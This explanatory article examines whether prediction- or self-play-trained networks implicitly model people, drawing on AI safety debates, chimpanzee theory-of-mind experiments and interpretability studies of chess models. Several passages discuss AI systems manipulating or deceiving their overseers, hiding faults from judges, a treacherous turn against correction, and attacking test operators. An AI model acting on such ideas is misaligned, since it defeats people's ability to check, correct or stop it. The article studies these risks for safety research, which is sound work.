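# Implicit models of other agents in systems trained only to predict or to win

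## Why would anyone want an AI that knows nothing about people?

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building powerful systems that have no concept of human beings. Such a system would work on physics, engineering or mathematics while people checked its output and kept the power to stop it. Because the system would know nothing about these people, it should be hard for it to deceive them or evade their control.

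*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a system that designs the mass transit network of a new city. Its builders first run it in a sandbox, a closed test environment, on data from an invented city, and then on data from stranger ones to see whether it copes. Each time it returns a reasonable-looking design with supporting metrics and arguments, and the people who examine the design approve of it. Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether the city should now build the network depends in part on what the system knows about its judges. Their approval is good evidence that the design works if the system knows only about transit. But if it also knows what people tend to approve of, it could use that knowledge to win their approval, and the judges could not easily tell whether it had.

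Ramana Kumar worked at the AI company DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their argument depends on how a system gains knowledge, so the two main ways of training one need explaining.

### Training to predict and training to win

A neural network is a large set of simple computing nodes arranged in layers. Each node takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by adjustable weights, combines them and passes on the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm, rather than an engineer, adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, and that through these adjustments the network learns to pick out features nobody specified. In a network for images, early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers to complex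 patterns such as faces. The network learns to pick out faces because the pictures contain them and doing so helps with the task.

A network's internal activations are the numbers its nodes produce for a particular input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every input, so they are the natural place to look for signs that the network is registering something about a person.

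A network can be trained to predict the moves in a large file of recorded chess games. It receives, say, the first twenty moves of a game and assigns a probability to every possible next move. If it gave probability *p* to the move the player made, its penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* falls towards 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty over all the games. The same procedure trains a language model, with words in place of moves. A predictor is a system trained only in this way. The penalty formula has no term for the players, but players produced every move in the file, and they differed in skill and in what they were trying to do.

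The other way is reinforcement learning. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a cycle in which the learner gets an observation, chooses an action, and receives a reward while the environment moves to a new state. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, and in modern systems a neural network usually computes it. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1 and can make later rewards count for less. In chess the reward could be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end.

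A learner that trains to win needs opponents, and self-play supplies them by using copies of the learner's current policy or earlier versions of it. In the general scheme of Zhang and colleagues, the trainer keeps a pool of policies, draws opponents from it, trains a new policy against them, adds that policy to the pool and repeats the process. Self-play has led to strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and some video games. A program can learn Go purely through self-play without ever seeing a game between humans, which is why Go comes up so often as an example of high ability without knowledge of people. The program still faces opponents, though, and from the program's side they are part of an environment that keeps changing because they are learning too.

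Developers often combine the two methods by training a language model to predict text and then rewarding it for answers that people prefer. The second step brings human judgement directly into the training.

### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" broadly, to cover any model that a system learns from what people say, do or approve of, as well as models of human thinking built for other purposes. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge an outcome with limited time and information. A system trained on approval learns about the procedures. If it optimizes hard enough for approval, it may produce outcomes that people approve of but would not want on reflection. This is a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once it becomes the target.

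Kumar and Garrabrant therefore call for an independent audit. Suppose, to use invented figures, that half of the transit designs a system might produce are good, and that the judges approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If bad designs get through only by accident, say 10 per cent of the time, an approved design is good with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90 per cent. If the system then learns what these judges tend to overlook, so that 60 per cent of its bad designs get through, that probability drops to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent, even though the judges are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant explain this using mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reveals about another. The more mutual information there is between the system's output and the judges' way of judging, the less their verdict adds. They compare this to an exam, which mostly measures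 how well students do on exam papers if they prepared by practising on past papers instead of studying the subject.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers trained a network on people's choices between summaries, then rewarded a language model for summaries that this network scored highly. The scoring network is a human model in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense. After 60,000 human labels, the labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96 per cent of a sample of Reddit posts and 84 per cent of a sample of news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time for the posts and 98 per cent for the news. The researchers concluded that the labellers were not judging the quality the researchers had in mind, perhaps because copying is quick to check.

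The copied summaries were at least mostly accurate, so this was a mild failure. However, a fixed rule with no model of anybody also did well, because it happened to suit a weakness in the labellers. The rule took the first three sentences of the text, and labellers preferred its output to the human summaries 97 per cent of the time for the posts and 89 per cent for the news.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system can be selected for hiding its faults from its judges even if it knows nothing about them. Suppose it produces a flawed design, the judges reject it, and the engineers change the system and try again. Over many rounds, this process favours systems whose faults the judges fail to notice, although no single version has learnt anything about the judges. They call this an "outer-loop" version of the problem and consider it much weaker, because the pressure acts only when people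 audit and repair the system, whereas a system that models people meets it far more often during its own optimisation. That seems right for a handful of audits, but it is less reassuring if millions of audits run automatically.

Kumar and Garrabrant's next argument concerns ordinary programming errors. If a mistake makes a system built for a limited task pursue some objective without limit, they would prefer that objective to be something abstract, such as solving puzzles, than something tied to human preferences. Their toy example is an objective with the wrong sign. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* later reported this mistake in practice. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the term that ties the model's output to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The labellers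 had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They called the result "maximally bad output". This is one bug in one project, but it fits the mechanism Kumar and Garrabrant described. The system had information about what people least wanted to read, and the reversed sign made it produce that text, whereas the same error in a puzzle-solver would only have made it very bad at puzzles.

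In their view, a system that encodes human values correctly carries a different risk, because outsiders can threaten what it values to get concessions from it.

Kumar and Garrabrant write that a good psychological model of humans would make it "much easier" for an AI system to break into computers that people believe are secure, hide what it is doing, or manipulate the people in charge of it. The model would help the system work out what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react. This argument matters most for human oversight, though it leaves open how much a system could do without such a model. Kumar and Garrabrant's two lesser concerns are that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system built to predict goal-directed people might come to contain goal-directed parts of its own.

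They do not present these reasons as decisive, and they list nearly as many difficulties. Useful tasks come from people, and a problem such as designing a transit network is hard even to state without describing the people who will ride it. Puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. For some work, a model of human thinking may be the best route to good performance. They ask for more practical research on systems without human models, including the "behaviorist genie", an AI meant not to model minds, and training on science and engineering alone.

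### Garrabrant and Shah in 2021

Two years later, Garrabrant gave a different main reason in a conversation with Rohin Shah, another researcher at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. The earlier essay had said that modelling people lies close to manipulating them. Garrabrant now explained that a system doing the first might slide into the second, but his chief worry was that an observer looking inside the system could hardly tell the two apart. He guessed that with twenty years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models its overseers to manipulate them from one that models them for legitimate reasons. If so, researchers could enforce a ban on all thinking about people but not a ban on manipulation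 alone.

Shah agreed that the distinction would be hard to draw, though he was more hopeful about oversight generally. He asked Garrabrant to picture a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans, and claimed that a system's position on it depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its training feedback. His example was iterated distillation and amplification, a scheme in which AI systems learn from human experts who have AI helpers. Shah argued that a physics system trained this way need not know much about people, while a system for sales or marketing will know a great deal about them however it learns.

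Garrabrant replied that the scheme has people oversee the work as well as supply it, and that overseeing draws on much of what it is to be human even when the task does not. Shah agreed and added that if people score only results, the scores can be fairly independent of humans. If they also score the reasoning behind the results, the learner will pick up information about them from the scores, because people have no standard for good reasoning that is free of human judgement. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the information a physics system gets about humans tenfold, though he said he had made that number up. For a sales or marketing system, it might add 1 per cent.

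In his summary of the conversation, which appears with Bensinger's transcript, Shah named the main counterargument: keeping a system ignorant of people rules out human oversight of its thinking, and that oversight could make it much safer. Garrabrant also saw a risk, because a learner without human guidance has to find its own way of reasoning by something like evolution, and people may not understand what it finds. He considered this risk and the risk of manipulation too different to compare directly, and wanted work on both because so few people were trying to do without human models. Shah thought the approach that uses human oversight was more than 100 times as likely to succeed. Neither had measurements, and much of their disagreement came from how far each trusted people's ability to inspect a system's reasoning at all.

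Shah gave what he saw as the best case for a system that knows nothing about people. People fear a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it can resist correction and then stops. The argument is that a system that knows nothing about humans could not carry one out, because success requires a model of them. Shah mostly accepted this for systems somewhat more capable than people, but not for far more capable ones, because a system that wanted resources would have reason to study the world, would find humans in it, and could learn about them fast. A listener also objected that a system that reasons about agents in general might attack whoever was running its test environment without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant agreed that thinking about agents in general was "already scary", though less so than thinking about humans.

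The hope for an ignorant AI therefore combines two claims. The first is that a learner can become highly capable while staying ignorant of people, even when people produced its data, set its tasks or share its environment. The second is that this ignorance would prevent it from defeating people's attempts to check it, correct it or switch it off. The claims need separate evidence, and the transit system could falsify either one. It might learn a good deal about its judges from passenger records, which describe what people like them do every morning. Or it might learn nothing about them and still leave the city with a bad network, after fifty rounds of rejection and repair had removed every fault the judges could see.

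## What would it mean for a system to lack a concept of people?

The plainest meaning of "a concept of people" would be a component that models other players, which programmers have long built into their programs. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys this work and defines an agent model as a function that takes some part of the history between two agents and returns a prediction about one of them, such as its next action, its goal, or whether it plays aggressively or defensively. A method from 1951 just counts how often the other player has made each choice and treats those frequencies as the player's strategy.

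An explicit agent model is a separate component that somebody built or trained to predict another agent's behaviour or state. Albrecht and Stone note that engineers can use such a component with different planning methods and can inspect it fairly directly. Engineers can also leave it out, so if every model of people were explicit, a developer who wanted a system with no concept of people would only have to omit that component.

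But information about other agents can also sit in structures that serve some other purpose, which Albrecht and Stone call implicit modelling. For instance, a learner may treat the other player as part of its environment, so that the player's habits shape what the learner expects to follow each move. For an ignorant AI, the relevant sense of an implicit agent model is narrower. It is information about another agent that forms inside a network nobody trained to produce it. A network that predicts chess moves might learn to estimate each player's strength because the estimate improves its predictions, and its developers may not know the estimate is there.

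Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013), in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, use the term differently. They wrote a program for a two-player form of poker with about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ situations that a player can tell apart, far too many for the program to learn what an opponent does in each. So they computed a small portfolio of complete strategies in advance. During play, the program estimates how much each strategy would win against the current opponent and shifts towards the best. With a portfolio of three, it could store just three numbers about the opponent, such as 10, 0 and −5, and it never estimates how often that opponent bets or folds. Bard and colleagues calculate that it would have won the 2011 computer poker contest for exploiting opponents. Albrecht and Stone also count this as implicit modelling, but the designers built the table of estimates on purpose, so it is not an implicit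 agent model in the narrower sense.

### Four grades

A system can have some information about people without having anything like a concept of them. Researchers share no standard scale for the cases in between, so the four grades below are a working scheme for this question.

A fitted response is behaviour that suits a particular agent even though nothing inside the learner varies with who that agent is. The fixed rule that summarised an article by copying its first three sentences is an example. It suited the labellers' habits very well, but it would have copied the same sentences whoever the judges were.

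A tracked trait is an internal variable that follows some property of the agent the system is currently interacting with, such as its speed or skill. An attributed mental state is a variable that represents what another agent sees, wants or believes, separately from the facts. For example, if a key is in the cupboard but a visitor thinks it is in the drawer, the system must represent both locations and use the drawer to predict where the visitor will look.

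A general concept of people is a single representation of people that the system can apply across individuals and tasks and use in planning. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about manipulation is easiest to picture at this grade, because a system could apply what it had learnt from passengers to the judges of its transit design.

One family of planning methods in Albrecht and Stone's survey uses a distinction similar to the one between tracking traits and attributing mental states. A "sub-intentional" model maps what an agent has observed to the probabilities of its actions, with no further account of its thinking. An "intentional" model attributes beliefs to the other agent, including beliefs about the agent that is modelling it. These beliefs about beliefs could be nested indefinitely, so the designer sets a fixed depth, and the model at the lowest level treats other agents as noise in the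 environment.

A system can respond in a way that suits a person without representing that person. Suppose a motion-sensing lamp lights the path when somebody comes home, and stays on for two minutes because the installer knew that the resident walks slowly. The lamp has no variable for the resident and would stay on just as long for a burglar or a fox. Its switch does track whether something is moving, which could strictly be called a trait. A lamp that timed each walker between two sensors and adjusted its delay would be a clearer case of tracking a trait. That takes only a few lines of code, so finding a tracked trait in a network should not by itself cause much alarm.

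The classic chess program is harder to classify. It uses minimax, which chooses the move with the best outcome on the assumption that the opponent always makes the reply that is worst for the program. Albrecht and Stone describe minimax as a special case of opponent modelling, in which the opponent's evaluation of any position is the program's own with the sign reversed. If the program scores a position at +3, it models the opponent as scoring it at −3.

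The program does contain a model of what its opponent wants, which programmers put there explicitly. But this model is only the program's own evaluation reversed, so it is the same for a grandmaster and a child. The program therefore has only a fitted response, one that suits a perfect player. It would not set a trap that a strong opponent could see through, even against a beginner who would fall into it. Programmers noticed decades ago that using knowledge of a real player's limits could beat minimax play. A program that estimated those limits from the opponent's moves would have a tracked trait.

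### The chimpanzee and the hidden food

Animal researchers have argued for decades about what separates attributing mental states from tracking behaviour. *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000) describes experiments in which a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food. Dominants took nearly everything they could see and reach, but subordinates often did well when only they could see one of the pieces. The subordinates might have watched which way the dominant went and gone for the other piece, so in some trials the experimenters gave them a short head start and made them choose before the dominant entered. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and cannot see.

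Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested whether chimpanzees track what others know as well as what they can see. In one condition, a dominant chimpanzee watched an experimenter hide food, and the experimenter then blocked its view and moved the food. Subordinates went for the food more often than when the dominant had watched the move. In another test, one dominant watched the food being hidden and a different one came in to compete. The subordinates again took account of who had been watching.

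Povinelli and Vonk (2003) objected in *Chimpanzee minds* that none of this required an idea of seeing or knowing. A chimpanzee could learn the rule "do not go after food that a dominant has faced". To work out that the dominant has seen the food, it must first notice that the dominant was present and facing it. That observation is enough to apply the rule, so also inferring a mental state would not change what the chimpanzee does. Povinelli and Vonk grant that chimpanzees represent behaviour in abstract categories, such as "threat display", and do not merely link single stimuli to responses. They argue that more controls of the same kind will not help, since each control gives the animal some behaviour to read.

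They proposed a test in which the animal has to draw on its own experience. A chimpanzee puts a red bucket over her head and finds that everything goes dark, then puts on a blue one that she can see through. She then sees people wearing these buckets for the first time. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she cannot be using a rule about how people with blue buckets behave, because she has never seen anyone wearing one before.

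Versions of this test have had mixed results. In *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) let chimpanzees handle objects that were either opaque or see-through. They later showed the chimpanzees a person using such an object, when both kinds looked opaque to the chimpanzees. The chimpanzees failed when the experiment measured whether they followed the person's gaze, but when competing for food, they tried to steal from behind the screen they knew to be opaque.

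*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, by Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, tested whether apes can anticipate what someone with a false belief will do. The researchers showed 47 apes a novel barrier, opaque for some and see-through at close range for the others. All the apes then watched a film in which an actor sees an object go into one of two boxes and hides behind the barrier while somebody moves the object and takes it away. Apes that had experienced the barrier as opaque looked longer at the box where the actor had last seen the object, while the other apes showed no preference. The difference was modest (p = 0.033, with 30 apes in the comparison), and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first.

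The results of the original food experiments also proved sensitive to the setup. *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?* describes eight later experiments, which confirmed that subordinates get more of the hidden food, but not that they choose it. In *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, Braeuer, Call and Tomasello again found that subordinates choose the hidden food, and concluded that this choice depends on the space in which the animals compete.

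According to the Open University's *6.3 Chimpanzees’ understanding of perception and knowledge*, Call and Tomasello have replied to Povinelli and Vonk that a rule about behaviour might explain any one study, but that the studies together are strong evidence that chimpanzees understand perception. That is a fair point if each study needs a new rule, and the barrier experiments strengthen it. But those experiments do not quite settle the question, because an animal that has looked through a barrier may have learnt only that it leaves a clear line to the food, and may apply a rule about clear lines.

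### Something between a rule and a mind

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, think there is a middle position. They start from the difference between tracking a thing and representing it. A woman who has no idea what a toxin is can still avoid toxic food by refusing whatever smells foul. She tracks toxicity by representing odour, which works as long as foul smells and toxicity occur together. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether beliefs can likewise be tracked by representing something else that occurs with them.

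Their answer uses two relations. An agent encounters an object when the object is near enough, lit and not behind anything opaque. It registers the object at the place where it last encountered it. A creature with these notions can predict that others will act on an object only if they have encountered it, and will act as if the object were where they register it. So the subordinate can work out that a dominant that did not see the food being moved will go to the old hiding place. The subordinate only has to link a rival, a piece of food and a location, which it can do without any idea of belief.

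The shortcut fails when someone doesn't realize that two names belong to the same person. Suppose Mitch has seen Charly in Baltimore but doesn't know that Charly is also Samantha. He does not believe that Samantha is in Baltimore. But registration is a relation to the person herself, whatever she is called, so if he registers Charly there, he also registers Samantha there. A creature that used only registration could not understand why Mitch would look for Samantha elsewhere. Butterfill and Apperly therefore suggest using tests based on mistaken identity to tell a minimal theory of mind from a full one. They do not claim that chimpanzees have either.

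A registration can differ from where the object really is, so it counts as a thin kind of attributed mental state in the four grades. The chimpanzee that avoids the dominant's food has at least a tracked trait, which is the direction the dominant faced, and the barrier experiments give some reason to credit it with more. A general concept looks doubtful, because Povinelli and Vonk report that chimpanzees begging for food did not prefer a person with a bucket on her shoulder to one with a bucket over her head.

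Butterfill and Apperly concede that prediction alone can never rule out behaviour-reading. They imagine a demon with unlimited computing power that knows everyone's past behaviour and every regularity in it. It could predict what people will do next without any notion of a mind. A large network trained on an enormous record of human behaviour is closer to this demon than any chimpanzee is, so the concession matters more for machines. They suggest looking for interference instead. When adults counted the objects they could see in a scene, they were slower and made more mistakes if someone else in the scene could see a different number. That person's view was irrelevant to the task, and a rule for predicting behaviour would not obviously produce the effect.

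The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for treating a thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. He held that if this predicts the thing's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, then the thing has those beliefs, and there is no further question about whether they are real. The stance adds nothing to a description of the lamp's wiring, but it is very useful for predicting the chimpanzee's behaviour. Dennett could accept the barrier experiments as a way of finding out how far those predictions hold.

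Dennett's view appeals to people responsible for a powerful AI, since what matters in the end is what the system will do. But if a system evaded its overseers as reliably, in every circumstance, as one that understood them, then on Dennett's view it would have beliefs about them, and nobody could say that it had beaten them in ignorance. The four grades leave that possibility open because they depend on what is inside the system. Looking inside is also useful in practice, because developers can test only some of the situations a system will meet, and its internal variables are evidence about what it will do in the rest.

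### How researchers look inside a network

Researchers can read and change every activation in a neural network. They usually start with a linear probe, a simple classifier meant to detect a property from the activations. They run the network on many cases where the property is known, record the activations, and fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. They then check that the probe works on cases it was not fitted to. Researchers have used such probes to look for information about chess players' skill and a game partner's speed.

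A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. For example, a delivery robot's network might have two inputs. The first, *d*, is 1 if the door ahead is open and −1 if it is shut. The second, *s*, is 1 if a nearby person is walking fast and −1 if they are walking slowly. The network computes two activations, *h*₁ = *d* + *s* and *h*₂ = *d* − *s*, and adds them to get its output. The robot moves forward if the output is positive and waits if it is negative.

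| Door | Walker | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Probe: *h*₁ − *h*₂ | Output: *h*₁ + *h*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | fast | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| open | slow | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| shut | fast | 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| shut | slow | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The probe identifies the walker's speed every time, but the output is always 2*d* because the two *s* terms cancel. The robot would behave the same way if the person stood still or left the building. Training did not remove the information about speed, because it did no harm.

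Comparing the trained network with an untrained one catches one version of this problem. Almost any random weights would also mix *d* and *s* in a way that a probe could undo, so the probe would do equally well before the robot had learnt anything. Suppose that a probe for speed in a larger network scores 90 per cent after training and 86 per cent before it. Most of that success comes from the input, and at most a small part comes from training. If the untrained score were 55 per cent, training would have made the speed much easier to read, although the network might still not use it.

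A causal intervention tests whether a system uses the information that a probe detects. Researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a different reading, then check whether behaviour changes as the proposed meaning predicts. When the door is open and the walker is fast, the robot's activations are 2 and 0. Changing them to 0 and 2 makes the probe read "slow", but the output is still 2 and the robot still moves forward. If the output were *h*₁ alone, the same edit would cut it from 2 to 0, and the walker's speed would be part of the decision.

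Interventions can also mislead. In a large network, an edit may produce a pattern of activations that no real input would cause, so strange behaviour afterwards is weak evidence of what the edited activations represent. Researchers can compare the edit with random edits of the same size and check whether the behaviour changes in the specific way they would expect. For example, if the edit is meant to represent a partner as slow, the robot should wait longer for that partner, not just drive badly. An edit that has no effect is also inconclusive, because the network may store another copy of the information elsewhere.

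The higher grades need more carefully chosen cases. To find an attributed mental state, a researcher needs cases where an agent's belief differs from the truth, as Kano and colleagues used with apes. A probe for where a person thinks the key is should still work when the key is somewhere else. Editing the variable it reads should change where the network predicts the person will look, but not its answer about where the key is. The network could pass both tests with a registration, so a case of mistaken identity would be a useful further test.

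Testing a system with unseen agents helps show whether it has one concept of people or a collection of habits. The researcher fits a probe on ten of the robot's partners and tries it on an eleventh, then on people in a different task. If the probe works only for the original ten, the network may have learnt ten separate patterns. Success with the eleventh could just mean that person resembles the others, so a good test changes the surface cues, as the coloured buckets were meant to do. If the system has a general concept of people, editing the same variable should also change its plans in each task.

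All these methods are better at finding a model of people than at ruling one out. Suppose a network represents a person as suspicious when two activations have the same sign and as trusting when the signs differ. The two activations determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them can separate the cases, so a linear probe would never recover it fully. A more flexible probe could, but it might also compute the answer from activations that the network itself never combines. Researchers can also probe only for properties that they have thought of and can label. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence for a developer who wants to certify that a system has no model of people.

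## Does learning to predict behaviour teach a network who is behaving?

A network that predicts chess moves will do better if it can estimate how good the players are, since a strong player and a beginner often choose different moves in the same position. If the game records do not include ratings, skill is a latent variable, meaning that it affects the data but does not appear in them. Whether the network learns to estimate skill depends partly on how much this would reduce its prediction error.

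### What a predictor gains by estimating skill

Suppose strong players find the best move 80 per cent of the time and weak players 40 per cent. Half the players are strong, and each player's moves are independent. Before the game starts, the best forecast of the chance that a player's first move will be the best one is the average, 0.60. The player then makes three best moves in a row. A strong player does this with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and a weak one with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the chance that this player is strong is now 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.064), or 0.89. The forecast for the fourth move should therefore be 0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.4, or 0.76.

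With natural logarithms, the unit of the prediction penalty, −log *p*, is the nat. An outcome that the predictor gave a probability of 1/e, about 0.37, costs one nat. After three best moves, a predictor that forecasts 0.76 pays 0.556 nats on average for the next move, while one that still forecasts 0.60 pays 0.610, about 0.054 more. The same sum for every possible record gives this table:

| Best moves in the first three | How often this happens | Chance the player is strong | Right forecast for the fourth | Extra cost of forecasting 0.60 (nats) |
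|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.8% | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 33.6% | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 26.4% | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.033 |
| 0 | 11.2% | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.070 |

Ignoring the player's record raises the average prediction loss on the fourth move by 0.033 nats. In a long game the increase approaches 0.086 nats per move, which is the full reduction in loss from knowing the player's strength for certain. These increases are small, but they recur on nearly every move of every game in the file.

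Telling strong players from weak ones improves prediction only because they behave differently. If both found the best move 60 per cent of the time, a predictor would gain nothing by telling them apart. Likewise, it gains nothing by learning any fact about people that doesn't affect the data.

The calculation also doesn't settle what form the estimate takes. A network could keep a count, such as three best moves out of three, and compute 0.76 from it without any variable for strength. In this example the count carries the same information as the probability of 0.89. An ideal predictor must have an internal state that varies with the player's record, so it is more than a fitted response, but only experiments can show what real networks contain.

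### Probability estimates inside transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on symbols from artificial random processes. Each process moves among a few hidden states and emits a symbol at every step. An observer who knows the process but sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. In the chess example, the hidden state is the player's strength, and the belief state after three best moves is (0.89, 0.11).

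The updating rule is η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**), where η is the old belief state and T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the chances that the process emits symbol *x* while moving from one hidden state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. In the chess example, the player's strength stays the same, so a best move multiplies the two probabilities by 0.8 and 0.4. Starting from (0.5, 0.5), that gives (0.4, 0.2), and dividing by their sum gives (0.67, 0.33). Two more best moves bring it to (0.89, 0.11).

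With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. For one of the processes, theory predicts that these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the network's last layer to the ideal observer's probabilities, and the mapped activations formed this fractal. It became sharper during training, and it collapsed when they paired the activations with the wrong belief states.

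In another process, some belief states give the same forecast for the next symbol and differ only in what they imply about later symbols. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between the belief states read from its activations closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched differences in the next-symbol forecasts (R² = 0.31). If this carries over to people, a network could represent something about a person before that information affects its prediction of the next word.

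Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network computes by the updating rule, and their processes had at most five hidden states. They suggested that each user in the training data is like a separate process, so a model would have to work out which user it is reading as well as that user's current state. They did not test this prediction.

Two experiments in 2026 came closer to real language models. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write ordinary text while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions, occasionally switching direction. He then trained a second network from scratch on this text alone, without telling it the direction. A probe on the second network's activations identified the current direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer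 with full knowledge of the process. Each word or word fragment supplied only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence, making the signal roughly as faint as the differences in the chess example.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models, without further training, 20,000-letter sequences from random processes that were unlikely to have appeared in their training data. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Causal interventions showed that the models were relying on this information. Overwriting the relevant part of the activations with the correct belief state left the models' forecasts about as good as before, while overwriting it with an unrelated one made them much worse.

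However, the sources in these experiments were mathematical processes, which are far more regular than people. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls it an open question whether the same geometry arises for the more abstract latent variables of ordinary language, such as the kind of discourse a text belongs to.

### A chess model that estimates skill

Chess allows a test with real people, because websites record players' ratings, which researchers can leave out of the training data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Each game was a string of characters that might begin "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learnt only to predict the next character. They were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.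 The larger network, with 16 layers, still made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time, and linear probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy.

Stronger chess players have higher Elo ratings. Karvonen fitted a probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, against 215 for a probe on an untrained network. But most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a crude guess would be fairly close. He therefore tested whether a probe could distinguish players below 1550 from players above 2050. The probe on the trained network was right 90.5 per cent of the time, and the probe on the untrained one 69.3 per cent. Some of the evidence about skill is easy to get from the moves themselves, but training made it much easier to extract.

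To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen averaged its activations between turns 25 and 35 of 2,000 games by highly rated players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weaker ones. He then added the difference, a "skill vector", to the activations while the network played the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish, rated about 1300. He also tried subtracting the vector, and repeated both tests on boards that began with 20 random moves. The table gives win rates over 5,000 games, counting a draw as half a win.

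| Network | Starting board | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers | 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers | standard | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers | 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The network plays badly on the randomised boards. Karvonen's explanation is that it predicts the next move rather than playing to win, and a game that opens with 20 random moves resembles one between weak players, so it predicts more weak moves. When he ran the skill probe on 4,000 such games, it classified 99.4 per cent as low-skill.

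The rise from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent is better evidence than the fall from 69.6 to 11.9, because many changes to a network's activations would make it play worse, but few would make it win 2.6 times as often. Karvonen also kept the changes small enough for over 98 per cent of moves to remain legal. On the randomised boards, a vector taken from the probe worked almost as well as the averaged one, raising the larger network's win rate to 42.2 per cent. This is evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects.

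### How a simulated beginner blunders

A network that imitates a weak player might represent the position poorly, or it might represent it well and still predict a bad move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *Playing Dumb*, using Maia-2, a network trained to predict the moves that people of a given strength will make. Maia-2 receives the player's rating as an input, in one of 11 bands from below 1100 to 2000 and above. The study therefore shows how a network uses a trait it is given, and is not evidence that such a trait emerges from prediction.

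Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They fitted probes for 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time whatever rating Maia-2 was simulating, and a probe fitted at one rating also worked at the others. This is perhaps not very surprising, because each concept is a fact about the board, which does not change with the rating.

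The researchers also retrained Maia-2's last layer, which converts the network's final activations into a choice of move. For each of 71 concepts, they trained a separate last layer to pick the best move and left the rest of the network unchanged. On new positions, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band, below 1200, rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It still reached 80.0 per cent when they trained the new layers only on activations from the highest rating. A linear layer can only reweight what the activations already contain, so the information needed to pick the better move was already in them.

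On positions that involved other concepts, the new layers did worse on average than the original layer in every band above the lowest, so they had not simply become better at chess. Jiao and colleagues also amplified internal features associated with each concept, without retraining Maia-2. This raised the figure in the lowest band to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they amplified randomly chosen features.

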